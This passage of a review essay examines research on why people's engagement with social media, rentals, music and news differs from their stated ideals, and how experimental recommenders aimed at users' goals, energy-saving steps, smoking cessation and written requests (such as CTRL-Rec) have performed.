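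When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally liked tweets in favour of those without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A company that follows stated preferences also has to break ties between items users like equally, and how it does so can considerably change what they see.

Nobody used the alternative feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed with it or been glad of it a month later. Its tweets came from a pool of about twenty, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. The pool may have contained no civil posts from the other side, even for users who would have welcomed them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

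In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2024), Steve Rathje and three colleagues surveyed people about a fixed list of qualities, including divisiveness, hatefulness and accuracy. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, US adults believe that platforms amplify negative, emotionally charged and hostile content, and think that they should not.

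This helps to explain why Twitter's users disliked the political tweets the ranking chose, but it is weaker evidence about what people want for themselves. Someone may think that platforms shouldn't promote outrage and still enjoy it. The labels also encourage socially acceptable answers, since few people will tell a researcher they would like more hateful content. And because the survey measured opinions, it can't show how often respondents click on the content they object to.

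### Which behaviour disagrees with what people say

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap depends heavily on which behaviour a company counts. The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each user followed. They then checked which of those posts X's algorithm promoted.

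The researchers measured agreement by the correlation between two rankings of values, which is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.30 between people's stated values and the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their stated values and what the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was much more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

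So people had chosen to follow accounts that broadly suited their values, and the ranking then favoured the posts that suited them less. The posts they liked and reposted also matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the algorithm treats these replies as a sign of interest and shows them more posts to argue with. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. In the weights X published in August 2026, it counted ten times as much.

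The explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. They analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up less than 7% of engagement. Their method also can't show what an individual thought of any particular post.

If they are right, the problem is less behavioural data in general than some of the actions that companies choose to reward. Follows and reposts are also behaviour, and they agreed with what people said about themselves. X could probably bring its feed closer to its users' stated values by giving replies less weight, without surveying them.

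### Twenty young adults design a feed

Audits on this scale reveal little about how people explain the gap. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 about it. They first gave each participant one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and counted how often they engaged with each post. Then they showed participants eight different posts from the same categories of source and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. The researchers classified sources as high or low quality mainly by using reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets out of 100.

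Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. The researchers had selected people for having this gap and excluded four who showed none, so the results don't show how common it is. They wanted to study how people understand the gap and thought earlier research had already established that it exists.

The test for a gap was also easy to meet. A participant counted as having one if she engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so giving a dubious website one coin was hardly a request never to see it. Someone who then clicked on a post from a similar site may have been following a mild interest, or may not have known that the source was unreliable.

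In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues hoped that designing for someone else would make participants less concerned with looking good. They then showed each participant the same posts ranked by the total engagement the originals had received on Facebook.

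The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and most were more satisfied with their own version. One called the engagement-ranked feed a "war zone". Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as an aim, and five mentioned entertainment. Participants also tended to include both political sides, and one deliberately put Fox News next to CNN.

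The opposite happened on Twitter, where sorting by users' own answers removed many posts from the other side. The pools of posts differed, which may fully explain the contrast. But people may also recommend a more balanced feed to others than they would choose for themselves. If so, designing for an invented person avoids one kind of flattering answer but encourages another, and the feeds show what participants think a young person ought to read more than what participants would read themselves.

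Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, thinking as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable. The gap between what these two wanted and what they produced came from a lack of knowledge, so better self-control or a more honest account of their wishes would not have closed it.

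### Self-deception or weak self-control

Even when a person's words and actions concern the same thing, the gap between them doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose the woman who wants to enjoy history documentaries had been a Quickflix customer, and had kept a film about the Thirty Years' War for three weeks while watching and returning six comedies. Her rental record would be the same whether she was deceiving herself about wanting to see the film or lacked the self-control to choose it on the night, the two explanations Ekstrand and Willemsen proposed.

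Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had ever watched a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented first. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing at the time. Another 31% said they were saving the "should" film for when they were in the mood, and 4% said they had liked the "should" film so much that they held on to it. Most therefore described something like weak self-control. But the answer options didn't include never having much wanted to see the "should" film, and people who were deceiving themselves would be unlikely to choose that answer anyway.

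The rental records offer better evidence, because customers with more experience of the service delayed less over worthy films. For a customer one standard deviation above the average in number of rentals, each step towards "should" added about 1.3% to the holding time instead of 2.1%. Customers who discovered that they didn't want documentaries would presumably stop renting them, but customers in general didn't stop. If anything, they rented slightly worthier films as they gained experience, although that trend was not statistically significant. Milkman and colleagues conclude that people learned to manage their present bias. That may be right, but Quickflix recorded only returns, so some customers may have learned to return documentaries unwatched.

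To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how people feel after doing what they said they wanted. A video service could take subscribers who ask for more documentaries and, with their consent, put a documentary first and hide the clips on randomly chosen evenings. The next day it would ask whether they were glad of how they had spent the evening, and compare their answers with those from ordinary evenings. People with weak self-control should be gladder after the documentary evenings, while people who had misjudged themselves should not. The evenings would have to be random because people who pick a documentary unprompted are probably already in the mood for one.

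Someone could also deceive herself about yesterday evening, so the service could offer to hide the clips every Tuesday for the next month, with no way to change the setting at the last minute. Milkman and colleagues describe a field study at a bank in the Philippines, in which women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more present bias were more likely to take up a savings product that restricted them. A self-deceiving subscriber might well accept the first month, but whether she renewed it after four Tuesdays without the clips would be more informative. A refusal would be weaker evidence, because people often don't realise how weak their self-control is.

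None of the studies above includes these measurements. Experiments that recommend items based on people's ideal preferences come closer to doing so, because they change what people are offered.

### A better feed or a different self

Even this test could give the wrong result for someone with an aspiration. The woman doesn't enjoy long documentaries yet, so after the first few she may honestly report that she would rather have watched clips. The test would then classify her as self-deceived, although she has only started to acquire the taste.

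Most of the studies don't measure aspirations. The Twitter users who wanted fewer angry political tweets could have enjoyed a better feed immediately, without changing themselves. The X users reported values they already held, and Kim and colleagues' participants were choosing for a fictional person. The rental study comes closest because it tracked the same people for four months and found that their behaviour changed with experience. But it didn't measure whether they had hoped to change, or whether they came to enjoy the films they had been putting off.

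A company could easily go wrong by using these studies as a guide to users' aspirations. Suppose a man wants to become someone who follows economics, but still finds most posts about it dull. If X asked him after each economics post whether he wanted more like it, he might well say no nearly every time. A feed ranked by those answers would soon stop showing him economics, much as a feed ranked by his clicks would.

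To detect his aspiration, a researcher would have to ask him what he wants to learn to enjoy, as well as what he wants to see. The researcher would then have to follow up over several months to see whether he was still trying, understood more, and had begun to enjoy reading the posts.

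## Controlled experiments with recommendations aimed at ideals and goals

Surveys and usage records describe how people respond to the feeds they already have. To find out what happens when a recommender aims at users' ideals or goals, researchers have to build one and compare its users with people who got something different. Several groups have done this, or something close to it, for news articles, household energy, music and quitting smoking. Participants often liked the recommendations, but the researchers found it much harder to show that anyone had changed.

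### A model trained on what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues first showed 898 people 52 social media posts, each linking to a news article. For each post, participants used sliders to show how likely they were to read the article now and how likely to save it for later. They also rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to.

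The researchers then picked ten articles with large gaps between those two ratings. For each article, they trained one model to predict how much a person would actually want to read it and another to predict how much the person would ideally want to read it. The models differed only in this training target. Both used the person's read-now and save-for-later answers for the other 42 posts as input.

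Once 898 people had said what they would ideally read, the models could estimate the answer for anyone who reacted to the 42 posts, so new users never had to answer that question. However, participants reacted by saying what they would probably do, not by actually clicking. Saving an article for later is rather like adding a worthy film to a rental list, so the input may already have contained some information about their ideals. A company with only click data might do worse.

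The models were moderately accurate. The article they ranked highest was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick from ten.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. Khambatta and colleagues randomly assigned each person to then receive the actual-preference model's top recommendation, the ideal-preference model's top recommendation or a random article. The key comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models' top recommendations differed. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual-preference model a story about a paternity scandal.

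| Average response (ratings on a 7-point scale) | Aimed at actual preference | Aimed at ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
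| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less but thought better of them and of the company that recommended them. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random articles on every measure.

The largest gain was in feeling better off, but that may partly reflect the type of article. Participants may have rated finance tips above paternity scandals simply because finance tips are supposed to make readers better off. The differences in willingness to pay and to return are harder to explain this way. But participants didn't actually pay or have a chance to return, and the difference in willingness to return was less than a fifth of a point.

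The choice of whether to read the recommended article was also unusual, because participants had to read something and the alternative was a random article from the set of ten. Of the people offered their supposedly ideal article, 60% chose the random one instead. Khambatta and colleagues then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, because otherwise only people willing to read it would have rated it. The benefits were similar whether or not people had chosen the article. On a real platform, though, most people who didn't want it would have scrolled past and gained nothing.

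A commercial platform might also lose more engagement than the experiment suggests. Khambatta and colleagues compared their models on the people in the training study for whom the two models chose different articles. The ideal-preference article scored about 15 points higher on those people's ideal ratings and 4 points lower on their actual ratings, so the actual-preference model was only slightly better at finding what people actually wanted. A model trained on millions of people's clicks would probably be much better at it, so a company that stopped using one would lose more clicks. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects, but the loss of engagement should then grow along with the benefits.

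Clicks can fall when recommendations serve people better. Martijn Willemsen, who wrote *Behaviorism is Not Enough* with Ekstrand, described an earlier experiment in a 2024 interview with the podcast Recsperts. People who received real video recommendations clicked less and spent less time on the system than people who received random ones, but they were more satisfied. They had found something worth watching and stopped looking. In the news experiment, by contrast, clicks fell because fewer people wanted the article.

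Khambatta and colleagues did not measure lasting change, because each participant read one article and answered questions straight afterwards. One result may show how a taste begins. Among participants who had turned the article down and then had to read it, those given an ideal-preference article rated themselves 0.27 points more likely to read similar ones in future. Perhaps the article was better than they expected. But the researchers hadn't predicted this result, the statistical evidence was borderline, and people don't always read what they intend to.

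### Steps of the right difficulty

Someone trying to change a habit needs more than one good article. Energy-saving recommenders have to decide what such a person should try next, and the one developed by Alain Starke and his colleagues uses a Rasch scale, a tool from psychological testing that places people and actions on the same line. The probability that a person already takes a particular energy-saving measure is:

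P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the person's ability and δ is the difficulty of the measure. If they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of already taking the measure. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

Each measure's difficulty is based on how many people take it. Starke, Willemsen and Snijders (2021), in *Promoting Energy-Efficient Behavior by Depicting Social Norms in a Recommender Interface*, describe a scale of 79 measures. Among respondents, 92% turned down the thermostat when leaving home for a longer period, and 7% used an efficient heat pump. They also report that 13% of Dutch households had solar panels. If we assume for simplicity that these percentages are the chances that a household with an ability of 0 takes each measure, the formula gives the chances for more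 able households.

| Measure | Difficulty, δ | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn down the thermostat when away | −2.4 | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Install solar panels | 1.9 | 13% | 29% | 52% |
| Install an efficient heat pump | 2.6 | 7% | 17% | 36% |

There is little point in telling a household with an ability of 2 about the thermostat. It has about an even chance of already owning solar panels, so if it doesn't, they are a plausible next step. For a household with an ability of 0, solar panels are a big step, so the system would instead recommend something that about half of such households already do.

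Like an engagement model, the model predicts behaviour, but the recommender doesn't put the most probable action first. If it did, it would recommend turning down the thermostat to everybody. A company can therefore use ordinary behavioural predictions to help people change if it ranks items differently. Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest that the scale could also give users a series of goals to work towards. A video service could try something similar with documentaries, although people may agree less about which films are difficult than about whether a heat pump is harder to install than a light bulb.

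The approach infers people's attitudes from their behaviour, so it can't distinguish someone with a strong aspiration who has barely started from someone who doesn't care at all. Both would get the same easy suggestions, though these may be sensible for a beginner.

*Beyond "one-size-fits-all" platforms* reports the first trials, in which researchers calibrated the scale on 263 people and tested the advice on 196 users. Tailored advice worked better than non-personalised advice. Starke, Willemsen and Snijders then ran two further studies for *Effective user interface designs to increase energy-efficient behavior* (2017). They found that tailoring reduced users' effort and made them more satisfied with their choices, which in turn led them to adopt more measures. They also followed up with users four weeks later and concluded that feasible advice can support a change in behaviour.

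However, adopting more measures doesn't necessarily save more energy, because the easy ones often save little. In the 2021 study, Starke and colleagues tried to make difficult measures more attractive to 207 owners of smart thermostats by showing how many other people had taken them. A message like "13% of households have solar panels" is not very persuasive, but the Rasch scale let the researchers truthfully say that a majority of more experienced users had taken a measure. Showing a high percentage made people more likely to choose that measure, but none of the messages directly increased the total number of measures they chose.

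Oonk, Starke and Willemsen (2025), in *Goal setting and signposting in a rasch-based recommender system*, tested whether setting a goal would help users. They asked some of their 202 Dutch participants to choose a yearly savings target of 600, 1,200 or 1,800 kilowatt-hours. All participants then received the 20 energy-saving measures closest to their ability and picked the ones they intended to take. Four weeks later, 160 of them reported what they had done.

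| Average yearly savings | With a goal | Without a goal |
|---|---|---|
| From measures people chose | 2,166 kWh | 3,880 kWh |
| From measures they reported taking four weeks later | 340 kWh | 294 kWh |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Overall, participants chose an average of 7.5 measures and reported completing 2.1, which accounted for about a tenth of the energy savings they had planned.

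The plans were probably too large, so this result is less discouraging than it looks for anyone who would rely on stated plans. At least 33 participants seem to have thought they had to respond to every suggestion by saying that they already did it or would do it. Some measures, such as insulation, also take longer than four weeks, and only 23% of participants owned their homes. Oonk and colleagues found that people who planned to save more went on to save more. But the study had no comparison group without the recommender, so it is unclear how many of the 2.1 measures people would have taken anyway.

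The experiment also didn't test whether a recommender benefits from knowing a user's goal, because the goal never affected the recommendations. Participants with a goal saw a progress bar above their list, but the system still chose the 20 measures closest to their ability. The goal disappeared after the first session, and people may need to keep seeing a goal for it to help. Oonk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which households received a 5% reduction target, along with education and feedback on their energy use, and cut their use by 5.1% over five months.

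A person's concern for the environment was also a poor guide to their place on the scale. Oonk and colleagues measured this concern with a standard questionnaire and found no correlation with ability. Some people with strong convictions were apparently still at the low end of the scale.

### Six weeks with an unfamiliar genre

Participants in a music study were more like the woman who wants to enjoy documentaries, because they chose a genre they would like to know better. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, asked Spotify users to pick from a list of 13 genres that began with those furthest from their existing taste. Classical was the most popular choice. Over the next six weeks, 338 people completed at least two sessions with an exploration tool, and 251 of them completed all four.

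The tool scored the tracks in the chosen genre with a weighted sum:

score = w × match with the user's taste + (1 − w) × match with the genre's typical tracks

Suppose a man who likes quiet singer-songwriters chooses jazz. A gentle vocal number might score 0.9 for matching his taste and 0.3 for being typical of jazz, and a fast instrumental might score 0.2 and 0.9. If w, the weight on his taste, is 0.8, the vocal number ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.78 against 0.34. If w is 0.2, the instrumental ranks higher, with 0.76 against 0.42.

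Liang and Willemsen randomly gave each participant a first playlist with w at either 0.8 or 0.2. From the next session, participants could adjust w with a slider. The researchers' previous study had shown that a slider's starting position affects how far people explore, but that study lasted only one session, and people rated playlists they hadn't yet listened to. In the longer study, people who had started with typical tracks set w only about 0.08 lower in the second session, and after that the groups behaved much alike. On average, people settled at about 0.6.

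The participants' ratings suggest that small steps aren't always best. When the chosen genre was far from their existing taste, participants rated the typical playlist as more helpful and satisfying after a week than the personalised one. This makes sense if, for example, a pop listener chose classical music because she wanted something different. The classical pieces that most resemble her pop songs might be easy to listen to, but they aren't what she asked for. Similarly, a woman who wants to learn about the Thirty Years' War could find a ten-minute film about a royal divorce irrelevant. An energy-saving recommender can avoid this problem because its easy and difficult measures serve the same goal.

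Participants found later playlists better matched to their taste and slightly more helpful, but no more satisfying. About 86% said they had played the first playlist at least twice, compared with 55% for the third. They may have lost interest in the new genres or in the study, which paid them £1 a session.

Liang and Willemsen also compared the tracks each person played most on Spotify at the beginning and end of the study. The average shift towards the chosen genre was small but statistically clear, at 0.034 on a measure where most people started between 0 and 1. It was smaller among people who used Spotify almost every day, presumably because the playlists made up less of their listening.

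There are several reasons to doubt that this was a change in taste. The researchers had asked participants to listen to the playlists, so some of the shift may have come from people following instructions. The measure covered only how energetic, cheerful, danceable and acoustic a track was, so someone who spent the six weeks listening to quiet acoustic pop could have moved closer to classical music without hearing any. Because every participant used the tool, something else may have caused the change, as Liang and Willemsen acknowledge.

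In the one randomised comparison, people who started with tracks typical of the genre moved further towards it than people who started with personalised tracks. But typical tracks are closer to the genre by definition, so playing them would change a person's listening record more. A measurement three months later, when nobody was giving the participants playlists or asking them to listen, would be more informative.

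*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) reports a study that lasted twice as long, at 12 weeks, and measured attitudes. Each day, 110 people from Southern Europe received recommendations of electronic music, a genre they hadn't particularly known or liked. Diverse recommendations made them more open to listening to it. This fits the early part of Knight's model, in which people enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar, although being open to a genre isn't the same as enjoying it. The study suggests that recommendations can change attitudes to music, but because the researchers chose the genre, it didn't test whether aiming recommendations at a person's own aspirations helps.

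### Messages for people trying to quit

Quitting smoking allows a more rigorous test, because the goal is clear and researchers can ask whether people have reached it. Many programmes send smokers encouraging messages, and experts usually write the rules for choosing them. Sadasivam, Cutrona and colleagues (2016), in *Collective-Intelligence Recommender Systems*, explain that these rules multiply quickly, since a system that distinguishes two genders, three age groups and three stages of quitting already needs 18.

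In an invented example, a smoker named John Smith worries that he will gain weight if he quits. Under the experts' rules, most messages about weight go to women, so he gets few of them and fails to quit. A recommender would send him more because he had visited a page about weight and given a high rating to a message on the subject, and in that version of the story he quits.

For *Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation* (2016), Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues asked 846 current and former smokers to each rate 20 messages from a collection of 261 by how much they agreed with the statement "This message influences me to QUIT smoking". The researchers then used a form of matrix factorisation to predict how a new smoker would rate each message. The system was therefore trained on people's own judgements of what would help them reach their goal, which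 are more specific than an ideal preference for one article over another.

Researchers randomly assigned 120 smokers to receive daily messages chosen either by a recommender system or by an older system that used experts' rules. On 73% of days, smokers in the recommender group agreed on average that the day's message influenced them to quit, compared with 44% of days in the other group. But among those who completed the follow-up after 30 days, 36% of the recommender group had stopped smoking for at least a day, compared with 32% of the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

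Faro, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Machine Learning Recommender System and Viral Peer Marketing Intervention*, ran a much larger trial with 1,487 smokers, most of whom were thinking of quitting or had set a date. After six months, 801 answered a survey. The protocol for a related trial, *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)*, reports that 35.4% of the recommender group said they hadn't smoked in the past week, compared with 40.1% of the group whose messages depended only on their initial readiness to quit. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If everyone who didn't answer was still smoking, the rates were about 20% and 21%.

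One likely reason is that the older system already worked well. In an earlier trial with 900 smokers, the odds of quitting were 1.7 times as high for people who received its messages as for people who received none. Both systems also drew on the same collection of messages. Perhaps any sensible message helps if it arrives at the right time, and choosing the best one adds little.

People may also not know what influences them. A smoker may give a high rating to a stirring message about seeing her grandchildren grow up, and keep smoking. A system that learns from her ratings will get better at finding stirring messages, whether or not they help her quit. The same doubt applies to the news experiment, where participants judged, a few minutes after reading an article, whether it had made them better off.

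Researchers could instead train a recommender to predict who quits, but each smoker would provide only one result, after six months and dozens of messages, so it would be hard to tell which messages had mattered. Ratings are plentiful and arrive within a day. *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages* describes a version with 500 messages that also learned to predict ratings.

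Faro and colleagues found a larger difference in another part of their trial. Among participants who answered the survey, 44.8% of those with tools for inviting friends and relatives had quit, compared with 30.8% of those without them. The comparison wasn't fully random, because everyone who had joined through a friend automatically got the tools, and these people may have had more support to begin with. Even so, helping people bring in friends and relatives may be more useful than improving the messages they receive.

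Adapt2Quit tests the recommender on disadvantaged smokers and also offers to refer them to a quitline. The 120-person trial gives some support for choosing this group, since the difference in ratings was especially large among smokers with less education. Ratings don't measure quitting, however, and the new trial has yet to show whether these smokers will quit.

### Limits that leave the ranking alone

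People can also act on a goal without any change to their recommendations. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that giving people the option to limit their own phone use substantially reduced that use, even though the experiment didn't alter the order of their feeds.

A limit that users set on their phones doesn't require a model of what they would ideally watch. They set it at a calm moment, and the phone enforces it later, for example at eleven at night. Researchers can also measure its effect directly from the phone, whereas the smoking and energy trials relied mostly on participants' own reports.

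Allcott and his co-authors also paid some people to use social media less for a while. These people continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. If so, a service that supports someone through the first few weeks of a change might help her a good deal, even after the support ends. But a limit that blocks the woman's clips after half an hour doesn't replace them with a documentary, and she may just go to bed or open a different app. A service could combine a limit with gradually longer films, but none of the experiments described here tested anything like that.

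### What each experiment could detect

The experiments differ most in how long the researchers waited and what they compared.

| Experiment | Follow-up | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues, news | Same session | Felt better off but enjoyed the article less | Fewer chose the article |
| Oonk and colleagues, energy goals | 4 weeks | No clear effect of goals on their view of the system | No clear effect on reported savings |
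| Liang and Willemsen, music | 6 weeks | Found later playlists slightly more helpful | Top tracks moved slightly towards the genre, with no group lacking the tool |
| Sadasivam and colleagues, smoking messages | 30 days | Found messages more influential | No clear difference in quitting |
| Faro and colleagues, smoking messages | 6 months | Main results concerned quitting | No clear difference in quitting |

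*Reading news with a purpose* stopped at an even earlier stage than the news experiment. Its 58 participants only named three topics they would like to explore, using another reader's profile that roughly matched their interests.

In the trials that found no effect on behaviour, the comparison groups were also getting help with the same goal. Smokers in both groups received messages about quitting, and energy users with and without a target received the same kind of advice. These trials compared one form of help with another, so the table doesn't show that recommendations aimed at goals please people without changing them. The trials didn't compare help with a feed that pulled people away from their goals, which is what critics say ordinary recommenders do. Khambatta and colleagues came closest to that comparison, but they didn't follow anyone up. An experiment that gave some people an engagement-ranked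 feed and others a goal-based one for several months would test the critics' claim much more directly.

Researchers can recruit enough people for these experiments. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments in which researchers emailed a link to recommended jobs to random samples of job seekers, 102,314 in March 2022 and 150,000 in June 2023. The first tested whether people would respond better to recommendations based on both their likely preferences and their chances of getting the job than to recommendations based on either alone. The results led the researchers to design one algorithm based on job applications and another that predicted hiring but also took account of applications and preferences.

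A model that predicts hiring learns from an outcome job seekers want, rather than from their opinion of a recommendation. This gives it an advantage over the smoking systems, although hiring records also reflect employers' past prejudices, as in O'Neil's example of Fox News. Each job seeker received only one email, so the experiments could test the response to a list but not the effect of months of guidance. To copy the method, a video service would first need to find out which subscribers had come to enjoy long documentaries, and its ordinary records would not show this as clearly as a hiring record shows that someone has found a job.

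## Prototypes that rank by users' written requests and values

The participants in these experiments picked a genre, chose an energy target or rated messages, but they couldn't tell the recommender in their own words what they wanted. Language models make it practical to let users do so. Researchers have recently built several systems that order posts or films by a written request, a list of interests or a choice of values. Two of them, one at Meta and one on the social network Bluesky, already have many users. The systems differ in what the user supplies and in which stage of the recommender uses it, and both differences matter to someone trying to acquire a taste.

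### A request as one more term in the score

*CTRL-Rec* makes a small change to an ordinary recommender. Micah Carroll and Smitha Milli, who had worked together on the Twitter study, built it with five colleagues. One of their examples is very close to the woman's case: a user might want thoughtful, long history videos even though she hasn't usually watched them. They keep the weighted sum of predictions that most large platforms use and add a term for the request:

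score = engagement score + w × request match

The request match is an estimate, based on what the user wrote, of how satisfied she would be with an item. Its weight is w.

Suppose the woman types "long history documentaries" into her video service. Her engagement scores are still 0.60 for a celebrity clip and 0.20 for a documentary. The system estimates a request match of 0.05 for the clip and 0.90 for the documentary.

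| Weight on the request, w | Clip | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.10 |

The clip starts 0.40 ahead, and each unit of the weight w raises the documentary's score by 0.85 relative to the clip's, so the documentary leads once w exceeds 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47. When the service used predictions of whether she would call an item worth her time, w had to exceed 1, because those predictions differed by only 0.40 between the two items.

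The weight she needs also depends on how strong her habit is. If she had a 90% chance of watching the clip and a 5% chance of watching the documentary, w would have to exceed 1. A company that uses one weight for everybody will therefore help people least when their habits are furthest from what they ask for.

Companies usually set such weights by trying different values on random groups of users and comparing the results. If a company judged the results by viewing time, it might choose 0.25. The clip would then stay on top whatever the woman typed about documentaries. *CTRL-Rec* suggests that a platform could let users set the weight themselves.

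Carroll and his colleagues ranked all the films twice, once by engagement and once by request match, and found that combining the two positions worked better than adding the raw scores. They suspect that the two kinds of score had very different distributions. If nearly all engagement scores lay between 0.01 and 0.05, for example, and request matches ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the request would decide almost everything at any ordinary weight. Positions are evenly spaced, which avoids this problem but hides the size of the gaps between scores. With only our two items, the clip is first for engagement and the documentary is first for the request. The documentary fits the request 18 times as well as the clip does, but it would lead only if the request counted for more than engagement.

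People describe only a small part of what they like, so a recommender that uses their written requests still has to learn the rest from behaviour. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues) compared collaborative filtering with a language model that read item descriptions and each user's past reviews on Amazon or Goodreads. The language model did about as well as collaborative filtering trained on around a million interactions, and combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. But the reviews were about things people had already tried, so this doesn't show that a sentence about a taste someone hopes to develop would be equally informative.

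### Judging millions of items at once

In *CTRL-Rec*, a language model estimates the request match directly by rating, from 1 to 5, how well a film fits a request. The film's score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a 10% chance to a 3, 30% to a 4 and 60% to a 5, the film scores 4.5.

Asking a language model to judge every item for each new request would be far too slow for a large service. Carroll and his colleagues therefore trained smaller models to imitate the language model's judgements. One model turns the request into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each film. The service then combines the two lists as in matrix factorisation. It can prepare the films' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one pass through a model. The researchers estimate that, with ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous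 requests, this would be at least 100 million times more efficient than asking the language model about each item.

The saving also lets the request influence candidate generation, the early stage that narrows millions of items to a few hundred. If that stage used only the woman's history, it might select 500 clips and no documentaries, and the ranking stage could not then show her a documentary, however much weight it gave her request.

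The smaller models learned from 220,000 simulated preferences. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote requests on behalf of users in the MovieLens dataset, and Meta's Llama scored how well randomly chosen films matched those requests. The requests fell into ten categories, including "aspirational" ("help me develop appreciation for...") and changing tastes ("I used to like X, now I want Y").

So the system's training data did include aspirations expressed in words, but the system was trained to predict whether a language model would label a film as fitting a sentence. Nobody watched the films or reported a year later whether they had come to appreciate anything. If someone asked for help in learning to love silent films, a system trained this way might recommend the most admired ones, even though a beginner would do better with a twenty-minute comedy.

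### Steering towards somebody else's films

Carroll and his colleagues tested how far requests could change a person's recommendations, extending the idea of reachability from a single item to a whole list. They took random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make the first user's top ten films resemble the second's. They used filters for genre and decade as a baseline, then added written requests from a language model acting as the user. The model compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times.

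The filters alone removed much of the distance between each pair's lists, which the researchers measured by comparing the average characteristics of the films in each list. Written requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% for pairs with similar recommendations and by up to about 45% for pairs whose recommendations differed more. The number of films the lists had in common showed a similar pattern.

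This suggests that people could change their recommendations a great deal by writing ordinary sentences, provided they knew which recommendations they wanted. The simulated user could see the target list, which a person with an aspiration can't. The target was also a list of films that the recommender had chosen for somebody with an established taste. Even if the woman could get the same recommendations as a devoted viewer of documentaries, those might be the wrong films for her to start with.

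### Nineteen film enthusiasts

The researchers also tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with the filters alone and eight minutes with both the filters and written requests. The order varied between participants.

| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
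| Could express preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Took a lot of effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |

The clearest result was that people found it easier to express what they wanted with the new version, which is unsurprising because the alternative was a menu of genres and decades. The evidence that it improved control and satisfaction was weaker, though both differences were statistically significant. The differences in effort and in films marked as interesting were not. Participants could also tell which version was new, which may have raised their ratings of it.

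*CTRL-Rec* concludes that the requests increased satisfaction without reducing engagement, but nineteen people are too few to rule out a modest reduction. The study also measured engagement by clicks on an "Interested" button, and clicking it is easier than watching a film. People who put worthy films on a rental list did more than click a button, and they still left the films on the shelf.

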